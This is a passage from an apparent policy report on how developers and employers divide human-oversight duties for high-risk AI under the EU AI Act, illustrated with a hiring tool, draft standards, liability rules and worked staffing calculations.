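Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the developer's oversight measures. *In Principle* reads this as letting the deployer decide how to carry out a measure, but not whether to. If the instructions require someone to review every score below 40 before a rejection, the employer chooses the reviewer, her hours, her workload and whether a colleague checks her decisions, but it can't have her review only one in ten of those scores.

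The employer's freedom therefore depends on how precisely the developer writes the instructions. "Ensure appropriate review" leaves the employer to decide almost everything, but if something goes wrong, it may have to explain to an authority why it thought a ten-percent sample was appropriate. Precise instructions restrict the employer more, but following them gives it a better defence. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat their duty on automation bias as a duty only to notify overseers. The instructions could then contain a paragraph on the danger of trusting scores too much and leave the employer to work out what to do about it.

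The employer can always do more than the developer asks. It can have two people assess borderline applicants, or refuse to use the scores for jobs where many applicants are non-native speakers. It has the most influence over the developer when it is deciding whether to buy the tool.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Under Article 25(1), a deployer can become responsible for the developer's duties in three situations, which the European Commission sets out in its draft guidelines.

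- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that offers the hiring tool to clients as its own product would do this.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

A modification is "substantial" if the developer didn't foresee it in its original assessment of compliance and it either affects that compliance or changes the tool's purpose. Moving an audio threshold within a range that the developer supplied shouldn't qualify. Retraining the scoring model on the employer's own past hires probably would. Paying a contractor to remove the step that withholds unreliable scores might, because that step was part of how the tool met Article 14. The employer could then have to redo the risk management,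 documentation and oversight design, even if it only meant to save its recruiters time.

Changing a system's purpose is the easiest way to take on these duties by accident. If a personnel department uses a general-purpose AI assistant to rank 50 CVs, although the developer has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the department has arguably turned the assistant into a high-risk system and become its developer in law. Without limits on its purpose, the assistant might have counted as high-risk from the start, so a clear exclusion protects the developer by leaving these duties with the employer. Article 25(2) normally requires the original developer to help the new one with information and technical access, unless the original developer has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

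It is unsettled how often someone must use an assistant in this way before its purpose has changed. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, an employer should assume that a standing procedure for ranking applicants with a general-purpose assistant is enough to change its purpose.

### What an employer can obtain by contract

The Act entitles the deployer to instructions with a minimum content, and some of that content is due only "when appropriate" or "where applicable". The tool's performance for particular groups falls under "when appropriate". An employer that wants to know how well the transcription works for Polish or Turkish speakers should therefore ask before it signs. It could also ask for:

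- the error rates at each available threshold, and the right to change the threshold;
- a trial on its own past recordings, with people assessing the same interviews independently;
- logs that show human actions as well as scores, in a form it can export and keep;
- training for overseers, and a named contact who can explain an odd result during a recruitment round;
- enough information to answer an applicant who uses her right under Article 86 to have the deployer explain the system's role in a decision;
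- repayment of losses that result from a failure of the built-in measures.

A contract is especially useful for a tool that the Act's exemption for older systems would leave outside the high-risk rules, because the parties can agree to follow Articles 13 and 14 whether or not the law requires them to.

Contracts generally decide who pays but don't transfer the legal duty. An employer remains responsible for appointing competent recruiters even if the vendor agreed to take that on. A company that puts its own name on a system has more flexibility, because Article 25 lets the parties allocate the developer's obligations differently. Bargaining power is the bigger limit, because a national employer with 50,000 applicants a year can negotiate, while a small firm will usually get the standard terms.

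Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a seller can credibly certify that people are able to take over from its AI only by promising to pay if they fail. But courts may refuse to enforce a promise much larger than the actual loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the buyer, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human capability as such an interest. Even if the promise is enforceable, a small developer might be unable to pay, because insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover in January 2026. The rejected applicant isn't a party to the contract and gets nothing from it directly.

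### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the company behind it. The captain of the *John S. McCain*, whom the Navy charged after sailors lost track of who was steering, fits the description well.

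In hiring, blame can move from the developer to the employer and then to a recruiter. The developer makes the employer responsible for a check in the instructions, and the employer assigns it to a recruiter in her job description. The recruiter can't change the threshold, redesign the screen or make more time for the check. Wilson and colleagues cite the scholar Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. By the same reasoning, the employer benefits from the recruiter's presence as much as the developer does.

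Developers can reasonably reply that only the deployer knows the setting. A company that sells to 300 employers can't know that one recruits mostly by phone from noisy warehouses, or that another's only recruiter is on leave in August. It also can't assign their staff. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that prescribing the same measures against automation bias for every use would miss important parts of the context. An employer that buys a tool, ignores the manual and overloads its staff deserves some blame.

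The reply is convincing for staffing, workload and authority, which no developer controls. It is much weaker for audio warnings and the order in which information appears, because an employer who knows the warehouse is noisy still can't add a warning to another company's software. A sensible division would assign each measure to whoever can change the cause of the risk, and would require the developer to say what it doesn't know about the setting so that the employer can find out. Article 9 supports this division but doesn't quite require it. Elish built her argument on accidents such as the Three Mile Island nuclear failure, which show that the pattern exists but not how often recruiters are blamed for the mistakes of hiring software.

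### Who pays when oversight fails

Liability law could correct a bad division of work by making the developer pay for harm that its design caused. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. As Bauer describes, it also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

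Suppose the developer of a hospital's tumour-detection software leaves out a warning for blurred scans and instead instructs radiologists to check image quality themselves. A tired radiologist misses a blurred scan, and the patient's treatment starts too late. Under the Directive, a warning in the manual doesn't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. If a court finds the software defective, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient, though the developer may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

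The rejected job applicant is in a worse position. The Directive compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or lost salary alone, so she has no claim unless the rejection made her ill, however badly the developer designed the tool. The employer isn't liable under the Directive merely for using the tool, though a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be treated as its manufacturer.

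In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have allowed courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. A developer of a high-risk system could have been at fault for designing it so that people couldn't oversee it effectively, and a deployer for failing to use or monitor it as instructed. The proposal would have linked the AI Act's oversight duties directly to compensation. The Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor.

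The applicant may have lost less than it seems, because the proposal excluded harm that followed from a person's own assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice. Wilson and colleagues note that this gave companies an incentive to say a system had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. A developer could have argued that the recruiter made the decision and the score was only advice, and the law would then have rewarded the nominal oversight it should have discouraged.

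That leaves the applicant mainly with equality law, data protection law and national rules on fault. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law requires the employer to prove that there was none. This helps her, but her claim is then against the employer, which may know little about why the transcription failed. Data protection law allows compensation for non-material harm. After the SCHUFA ruling, an employer also can't assume that a recruiter's final click exempts it from the rules on automated decisions. The employer may have to pay the applicant first and then try to recover the money from the developer, under a contract that the developer probably drafted.

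## Decide what to follow while no standard binds

A draft European standard on human oversight could partly settle how the developer of the hiring tool and the employer that buys it divide the work. Until it is final, following it gives neither company legal protection. The employer must still write its oversight procedure and be ready to defend it if an applicant complains. Several public bodies have published guides that can help, but they carry little legal weight and cover different questions.

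### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have often limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission requests a standard. For AI, it turned in 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and it replaced that request with a new one in 2025.
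2. A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, drafts the text. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the Act, but they neither vote nor draft.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest may comment.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.
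5. The presumption of compliance applies from then on. A member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard falls short, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Until the standard is cited, a developer can't satisfy an authority by pointing to the draft. Most developers will probably follow the standard once it is cited, even though it is voluntary, because a developer with a different design would have to justify it from scratch while its competitors relied on the presumption of conformity.

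The presumption will help the developer much more than the employer. The Commission's request covers Article 14 and several other articles, but not the employer's duties in Article 26. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the oversight standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. One of the Commission's criteria for accepting a standard is that its requirements concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A harmonised standard therefore probably won't specify how many recruiters an employer should assign, but the employer can expect better controls and clearer instructions from the developer.

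If CEN and CENELEC deliver no standards, or inadequate ones, the Commission can adopt "common specifications". KAN's *Omnibus packages* describes these as an alternative to harmonised standards, laid down in implementing acts. A developer that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity, and one that doesn't must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends that the Commission use them only in well-defined exceptional cases and draft them more openly. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any for AI, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It said it could issue guidance in the meantime.

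### What is known of the draft on human oversight

The draft is numbered prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026), the German electrical engineering association VDE still expected oversight to share a standard, EN 18229-1, with logging and transparency. Readers who find EN 18229-1 cited for oversight in an older guide will need part 3 instead.

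Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells the text from €105.20, but the contents list is free and includes three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of the words, a compliance officer who rereads last month's rejections is doing retrospective review, a recruiter who responds to a warning about poor audio is making an alert-triggered intervention, and a technician who watches the scores during a recruitment round is doing continuous monitoring. The draft's own definitions may be narrower.

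Other clauses deal with these subjects:

- the time available for a reaction, and cases in which a person can't technically intervene in real time;
- overload and conflict;
- the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer, and limits on the residual risk;
- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it;
- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state;
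- the independence and competence of the people who check biometric matches.

The clause titles don't show what the clauses require. A clause called "Reaction timeframe" might set a limit, or it might leave the developer to choose one and write it down. "Testing for automation bias" could mean a demanding experiment or a short questionnaire. The category "retrospective review" doesn't show whether a monthly audit would be enough by itself to satisfy Article 14.

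An employer can still turn the titles into questions for a vendor before signing a contract. It can ask how long a recruiter has to respond to a warning before the tool sends a rejection, and what happens if 60 warnings arrive in one afternoon. It can also ask which risks the vendor has left to its customers, how large those risks are, and whether anyone has tested if recruiters follow an incorrect score. A vendor that takes part in European standard-setting should expect these questions.

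The text may change before publication, and the Commission may not accept the result. When its officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. If the Commission does cite the standard, the developer should read its Annex ZA first, because that annex shows which parts of the Act each clause is meant to cover, and the presumption of conformity applies only to those parts.

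### Comparing the interim guides

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published the most direct commentary on Article 14, a guide that it says isn't legally binding (AESIA, 2025). The agency developed the guide with participants in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies work with the authorities to prepare AI systems for the Act. The guide goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and divides the measures between developer and deployer, using an insulin pump and a system that grants social aid as invented examples.

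AESIA's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces a wrong output to test whether staff notice. In the hiring tool, a recruiter might find a score of 20 percent beside an excellent interview. The employer would have to keep such cases out of real decisions. AESIA also recommends that deployers run acceptance tests before using a system and follow any training with an assessment. Other parts of the guide are vaguer. For example, an employer could set up the recommended "multidisciplinary organizational structure" of managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors and still have nobody listening to the recordings. AESIA last revised the guide in December 2025, before the 2026 amendment, and the guide refers readers to the older draft standard.

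The EDPS wrote its 2026 checklist for EU institutions, so a private employer has no duty to follow it. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes it as useful to companies too, and for deployers that seems right. The EDPS asks about matters that an employer controls and a developer doesn't, such as who may suspend the system, how staff escalate doubtful cases and whether anyone investigates the cause of a failure. It also asks about measurements, including error-detection rates and reaction times. A good score on a checklist is weaker evidence that oversight works than an experiment with real overseers, but an employer that can't answer the questions has probably not organised its oversight.

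ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, are preparing ISO/IEC 42105, "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". Comments on the draft closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). A developer that sells in many countries may want one text for all of them, but following an international standard does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission has ruled that the better-known ISO/IEC 42001 is unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, because the standard and the Act are based on different ideas of risk. That ruling doesn't determine whether ISO/IEC 42105 will be suitable, but it is a reason not to treat an ISO certificate as proof of compliance.

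The Commission's guidelines will probably matter most to an employer. Its draft guidelines on classification help an employer decide whether the high-risk duties apply, but not how to oversee a system once they do. The 2026 amendment requires guidelines on Article 26, which should address the employer's duties directly. These won't bind courts, but a national authority will need a good reason to depart from them.

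| Document | Written for | Legal weight for a private employer | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Mainly developers | None until citation; even then, no presumption for Article 26 | Questions to a vendor |
| AESIA's guide | Developers and deployers | Not binding; shows how one national authority reads Article 14 | Dividing the work, planning forced errors |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Organisations in any country | None under the Act | A common approach across countries |
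| EDPS checklist | EU institutions | None, but it comes from a data protection authority | Checking a working procedure |
| Commission guidelines on Article 26 | Those applying the deployer's duties | Not binding on courts, but influential | Settling what "necessary" support means, if they go that far |

A private employer writing its first procedure would do best to start with the EDPS checklist and add the forced errors from AESIA's guide. A developer should buy the draft standard, since €105 is little compared with the cost of redesigning a product. Following a guide does not excuse either of them from complying with the law, or the employer from following the developer's instructions.

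### Make a choice and write down why

No document gives the employer a safe answer, so the employer should be able to show that it reached its own answer sensibly. That takes a short record of each important choice, written at the time rather than after the first complaint.

Suppose the instructions for the hiring tool require "appropriate review" of every score below 40 before a rejection, and 150 of 400 applicants score below 40. The employer has to decide how much of each 12-minute interview a recruiter must watch. It tries three methods on 150 low-scoring recordings from last year. Recruiters who watch whole interviews find 12 people they would have invited, and those who watch the first four minutes find nine of the 12. Those who read only the transcript find four, which is unsurprising because bad transcription caused many of the low scores.

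| Entry | What the employer writes |
|---|---|
| Question | How much of a low-scoring interview must the recruiter watch? |
| Binding rules | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR, the developer's instructions |
| Options | Whole interview, 30 hours per round; four minutes, 10 hours; transcript at three minutes each, 7.5 hours |
| Evidence | The trial: 12, nine and four suitable applicants found |
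| Choice and reason | Whole interview; the shorter methods miss suitable people because of a known fault in the tool |
| What would change it | Better transcription, or a new trial in which four minutes finds at least 11 of the 12 |
| Decided by | Head of personnel, after hearing the recruiters and the compliance officer |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner after a triggering event |

Watching whole interviews takes 20 hours more per round than the four-minute method, which costs €900 at €45 an hour. But EU data protection authorities expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. An employer using the four-minute method would have to explain why the last eight minutes were irrelevant, and its own trial suggests that they aren't. Reading only transcripts would save two and a half hours more than the four-minute method, but lose eight of the 12 suitable applicants. The employer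 has good reason to make managers put that trade-off in writing, because few would be willing to sign it.

Completing the entries in order also helps the employer. It should remove the options that binding law excludes before it compares costs, or it may spend weeks refining an unlawful procedure. It should include at least one option stricter than the one it prefers, because a record with a single option doesn't show why the employer chose it. It should also decide in advance what evidence would change its choice.

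Six months is only a suggestion, and an employer that recruits often might instead review after every third recruitment round. The employer should review sooner if the Commission cites the standard or issues its guidelines, if the developer changes the tool or its instructions, or if a complaint reveals an error that the recruiters missed. The record should also name the version of each guide the employer used, because an employer that followed a draft from August 2026 could not truthfully say it had followed the European standard.

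Such a record could give an opponent evidence that the employer knew of a safer option and rejected it to save money. But an employer without a record has to reconstruct its reasons two years later, perhaps after the people who made the decision have left. Authorities also consider negligence and the measures a company took when they set a fine. The risk from keeping a record is greatest for an employer whose real reason was cost alone, and such an employer should change its decision before considering how to document it.

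### The case for and against wide discretion

Discretion lets organisations fit oversight to the work. A bank that screens 50,000 graduates can compare scores between groups and find a pattern that no single recruiter would see. A warehouse that hires a dozen people a year has too few candidates for this comparison, but its manager can listen to every interview. A detailed rule written for the bank would waste the warehouse's time, and the bank would miss the pattern in its scores if it followed a rule written for the warehouse.

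Letting employers choose their own methods also helps people learn which work better. If one employer hides the AI's score until the recruiter has given her own rating and another adds a second recruiter, somebody can compare the results. If lawmakers had prescribed one of these methods in 2024, everyone might now be using the worse one. Detailed rules are also easy to obey without achieving anything. If the law required five minutes per file, some recruiters would leave the file open for five minutes without reading it.

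Almost any oversight arrangement can pass if there is no criterion it can fail and nobody has to show results. For example, two employers might use tools that each wrongly reject 20 good applicants in a year. Recruiters at the first catch 18 of these errors before the rejections go out, while those at the second catch two. Both employers can describe their arrangements as "commensurate with the risks". An inspector who sees only documents might even prefer the second employer's arrangement if its documents are better written.

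Competition won't correct this. The second employer saves staff time, and the 18 people it wrongly turned away don't know that they were good enough. The careful employer pays for checks that its rival skips and gets no legal credit for them.

Laux expected technical standards to supply the practical detail missing from the Act, and they may do so for developers. The European Commission checks whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible and objectively verifiable. If it applies these criteria strictly, it can't accept an oversight standard that only requires developers to take appropriate measures. But a standard about product design will leave most of the employer's discretion intact, including over the recruiter's workload, which may matter more than any control in the software.

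The law could let employers organise oversight as they choose but require them to state in advance what share of serious errors their overseers should catch, test whether the overseers meet that target, and keep the results for inspectors. Some employers would set an easy target, but an inspector could then ask, as she cannot now, why one employer aims for 50 percent when others in the same trade aim for 85.

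A harder objection is that nobody knows for certain which rejected applicants would have done well, so the test would rest on a second opinion from other recruiters, who have prejudices of their own. Small employers would also have too few cases for a reliable result. If the tool makes four serious errors a year, catching three instead of two raises the detection rate from 50 to 75 percent but may be luck. Developers could pool anonymous results from many customers, and the smallest employers might need only to take part in such a pool. These difficulties are reasons to keep the testing duty modest, but not to abandon it.

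### Who writes the standard

A limit on the risk that developers may leave to their customers would affect developers' costs, so employers and job applicants have some interest in who sits on JTC 21.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the committee works. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group complained that the public can't see who the members are, whose interests they represent or what the minutes contain, and that big technology companies prevail. Six months earlier, the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU Court of Justice referred to the Commission's detailed monitoring of such standards.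 The Commission then accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final text, but maintained that the technical content belongs to the standards organisations.

The evidence on who dominates is poor. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a headcount doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission has no official figures. The committee's online platform shows Commission officials only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders can hardly check either side's account while the experts' affiliations stay secret.

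Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses do have seats, and EU funding helps them take part. The European Trade Union Confederation, which probably comes closest to representing job applicants, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work. The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is persuasive for the design of a stop function, but less so for limits on residual risk, where the experts' employers may have money at stake.

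The Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways to make the bodies' procedures more open, and publicised her request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission doesn't have to comply. In 2024 the Court of Justice gave the public a right of access to cited standards, but for now the Commission treats drafts and minutes differently. A job applicant will be able to read the oversight standard for free once it has legal effect, but by then it will be too late to comment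 on it.

The Commission proposed a wider reform of standard-setting in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission expects to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and strengthen duties to involve small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities. It would also let "interim deliverables" support compliance until a full standard is finished. Such deliverables might have given developers something firmer than a draft to follow this year.

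Speed and participation can conflict, because a large company can assign three engineers to a six-week deadline, while a consumer group may have one person for ten committees. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the reform on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and lists slow adaptation to software as a fault of the present system. Small-business organisations also support the reform's aims, but they call for stronger representation than the Commission has offered in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

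The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform, so it may come too late for the first AI standards, which were first requested in May 2023. If they took six years, the present average, they would be ready in May 2029, about a year and a half after the duties for recruitment begin. If they took four years, they would be ready in May 2027, and developers would have seven months to adapt their products. Employers would have less time, because they can't write their part of the procedure until they have seen the developer's.

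## Match oversight to the system and its setting

An employer that must write its own oversight procedure can't simply copy one from elsewhere, as two descriptions of insulin pumps show. In an invented example from AESIA, the system proposes the next dose and a doctor validates or adjusts it before the patient receives it. Gaube and colleagues describe devices that adjust the insulin supply automatically, often while the patient sleeps. A doctor couldn't approve each of those adjustments overnight, so the patient responds to alarms and can switch to manual control, and clinicians review the data every three months. Both arrangements could be reasonable, even though the illness and the worst outcome are the same.

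Laux writes that many choices in designing oversight depend on an AI system's "local characteristics", the features of a particular system in a particular setting. Seven deserve attention: the time available to react, the volume of outputs, how the system makes mistakes, the consequences of those mistakes, whether anyone can know the right answer, how much the system does by itself, and what information staff have that the system lacks. An organisation can establish most of them before it starts using the system.

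### Time to react

An overseer can watch an AI system live and step in if there is enough time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this synchronous oversight. Without enough time, the system needs an automatic safeguard, and people can only review its logs later (asynchronous oversight). Time pressure can vary within a sector, so the sector is a poor guide to which kind of oversight a system needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes tasks without time pressure as common in healthcare, but a radiologist reading an emergency head scan may have only minutes.

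The organisation should also find out what happens when someone stops the system. A hiring tool can be stopped for a weekend, but air traffic control has to keep working while aircraft are in flight. Many air traffic control organisations therefore keep a basic backup system that does just enough to land every aircraft safely, as Gaube and colleagues explain. Where stopping the system is dangerous, a stop button is useful only with a fallback like this.

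Reaction time has to be measured under realistic conditions. Software called MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, but the software could push again five seconds later. Two other switches disconnected the software from the controls. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push and act immediately. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the push but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

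In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data triggered the software on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The crews hadn't reacted as Boeing assumed they would. On the flight before the first crash, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, found the right switches and landed. The override worked, but Boeing had no good evidence that most crews would use it in time.

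Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) reports that more than 200 airline pilots took part in simulator evaluations for the newer 777-9, and that some crews faced unexpected malfunctions. An employer can run a cheaper version by timing recruiters' responses to an audio warning on an ordinary afternoon, with the phone ringing and 40 other alerts on the screen, since it would learn very little from a vendor's demonstration with a single alert.

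### Volume and staffing

An organisation should count the system's outputs on its busiest days and time how long it takes to review one carefully. It can then tell whether people can review every output or only a selection.

Suppose a system produces 2,000 outputs a day and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 133 hours. If each reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, the organisation needs 23 reviewers. With only three, it has 18 hours of reviewing time, or about 32 seconds per output. It could instead use alerts to select 10 percent of outputs for review. Those 200 cases would take a little over 13 hours, which three people can manage.

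Now suppose that 2 percent of the outputs, or 40 a day, are wrong, and that the alerts catch 60 percent of those. The reviewers receive 24 of the wrong outputs, and the other 16 take effect without review.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Time per reviewed case | Wrong outputs that reach no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything properly | 23 | 4 minutes | 0 of 40 |
| Review everything quickly | 3 | 32 seconds | 0 of 40, on paper |
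| Review only alerts | 3 | 4 minutes | 16 of 40 |

Quickly reviewing everything is probably the worst of the three options, even though it looks best in an annual report. Reviewers can't watch a 12-minute interview in 32 seconds, so they would have little choice but to accept the output.

The choice between the other two depends on how much harm an error does. Full review takes 120 more hours a day than reviewing alerts. At €45 an hour, that costs €5,400 a day to catch up to 16 more errors, or about €340 each if the reviewers miss nothing. This would be a lot to spend to restore a deleted holiday photo but very little to find a missed brain haemorrhage.

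The three reviewers also have more than four hours left each day, enough to check 70 outputs that raised no alert. Fewer than one in 100 of these outputs are wrong, so the reviewers would find only about three errors a week. Catching these errors protects very few people, but after a few months the checks give the organisation a fair estimate of how many errors the alerts miss. If the alerts miss too many, the organisation can ask the developer for a more sensitive threshold.

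### How the system errs

The developer's accuracy figures are a starting point, but they may come from a different population. The organisation should have competent people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers, including cases that raised no alert. It should then compare error rates across groups and conditions, such as applicants with good and poor microphones.

How often a system makes errors affects what reviewers can usefully do. At four minutes per case, a reviewer handles 90 cases a day. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, she encounters an error about once every 11 working days. Vigilance fades over such stretches, so when errors are rare, staff time is usually better spent checking alerts and samples than watching constantly.

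The visibility of errors matters as much. A fit score of 38 percent based on a garbled transcript looks like any other 38 percent. To test visibility, the organisation can take 20 known errors and check what, if anything, on the overseer's screen would have revealed each one. If only the original recording would have revealed an error, the overseer needs access to the recording. If the fault is a small disadvantage spread over hundreds of applicants, no individual file will reveal it, so someone has to compare groups of applicants.

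### What an error costs and whether anyone can undo it

The best way to learn how much harm errors do is to trace a few past ones to the end and find out who noticed them, how long the correction took, and whether the person affected got back what they had lost. A platform can restore a deleted photo in a minute, but an employer usually can't give a wrongly rejected applicant the job. Where harm is serious and hard to undo, someone should check the output before it takes effect. In other cases, correcting it later may be enough.

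Sources disagree about how far to take this. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when the volume is high, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer calls it disproportionate to require human review before every decision. He compares it to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He would rely more on testing, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities whose resolution he criticises, considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek redress only after a decision has affected them.

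Palmer keeps prior review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, so the two sides are closer than the red flag suggests. They mainly disagree about how large that class is, and a job rejection is hard to exclude. A circuit breaker also works better against one fault repeated across hundreds of cases than against a single badly recorded interview.

### Whether anyone can know the right answer

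How easily people can check an AI system's output depends on the setting. A later scan or an operation often shows whether a patient had a brain haemorrhage, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Moderators can know every fact about a joke and still disagree about whether it breaks a platform's rules. Fairness is harder still to judge. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

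A simple check for a shared standard is to have two competent people decide the same 100 cases separately. If they agree on 95, the organisation can measure both the system and its overseers against that standard. If they agree on only 65, an overseer who departs from the system's output may simply hold a different opinion. In that case, the organisation needs written criteria, recorded reasons, a second opinion in close cases and an appeal that can succeed. It should also choose its definition of fairness openly, because otherwise whoever sets up the dashboard will choose it by default.

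### What the system does alone and what the staff know

The degree of automation in practice can differ from the degree described in the manual. To check, the organisation should follow about ten real outputs from start to finish and note what happens if nobody intervenes. If nothing happens until a person decides, that person needs enough time and evidence to reach their own view. If the software acts by itself, people can only influence a decision in advance, for example by setting a threshold, or correct it afterwards, as Laux explains. They then need good monitoring and ways to stop the system and reverse what it has done. Baum and Laux argue that the criteria for effective oversight differ between the two positions, so an organisation that misjudges which one its staff occupy will prepare them for the wrong role. The position is especially hard to judge with AI agents, which may take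 many steps between human checks.

People add most when they have information the system lacks. Patients with insulin pumps compare the device's advice with how they feel, what they have eaten and whether they have exercised. A recruiter may know that the job has changed since the developer trained the tool. An employer can ask its recruiters to explain in writing why they would depart from the score in 30 past cases, then check whether the tool had the information they relied on. If most of their reasons draw on information the tool never receives, individual review is worthwhile and should go to the people who have that information. If the recruiters see only the same transcript and score, a second look will add little, and the employer should give them more information or use their time differently.

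### Recruitment, diagnosis and content moderation compared

The table applies the list to the hiring tool, software that looks for bleeding in emergency head scans, and software that removes posts from a social network. The first two examples draw on cases that Gaube and colleagues worked through. Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but its high volume makes it a useful contrast.

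| Characteristic | Recruitment | Emergency head scans | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Days | Minutes to hours | Short, because posts spread |
| Volume | Hundreds per round | Limited by the number of patients | Far more than people can read |
| How it errs | Low scores after poor transcription, hidden in a number | Missed bleeding and false alarms, especially with poor images | Wrong removals, and harmful posts left up |
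| Cost of an error | A lost job, seldom reversible | Disability or death | Often small and reversible; threats are an exception |
| Right answer | Rarely knowable for rejected applicants | Often emerges later | Often a matter of interpretation |
| Automation | Scores applicants; a recruiter decides | Flags scans and reorders the queue; a radiologist reports | Removes many posts by itself |
| What staff know | The job and the original recording | Symptoms, history and earlier scans | Language, humour and local events |

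In recruitment, a person has time to check low scores before any rejection goes out, and applicants wait a few extra days at most. But reviewers can't learn from outcomes they never see, so the employer also needs written criteria and comparisons between groups.

A radiologist interprets every head scan and signs the report whatever the software finds, but the software can affect how soon she reads it. If the software misses a haemorrhage, the scan may wait behind flagged ones, and an accurate reading later can't undo the delay. She may also be less suspicious of an unflagged scan. A hospital therefore needs someone to monitor how long unflagged scans wait and how many turn out to be urgent, because a radiologist can't see these patterns from a single case.

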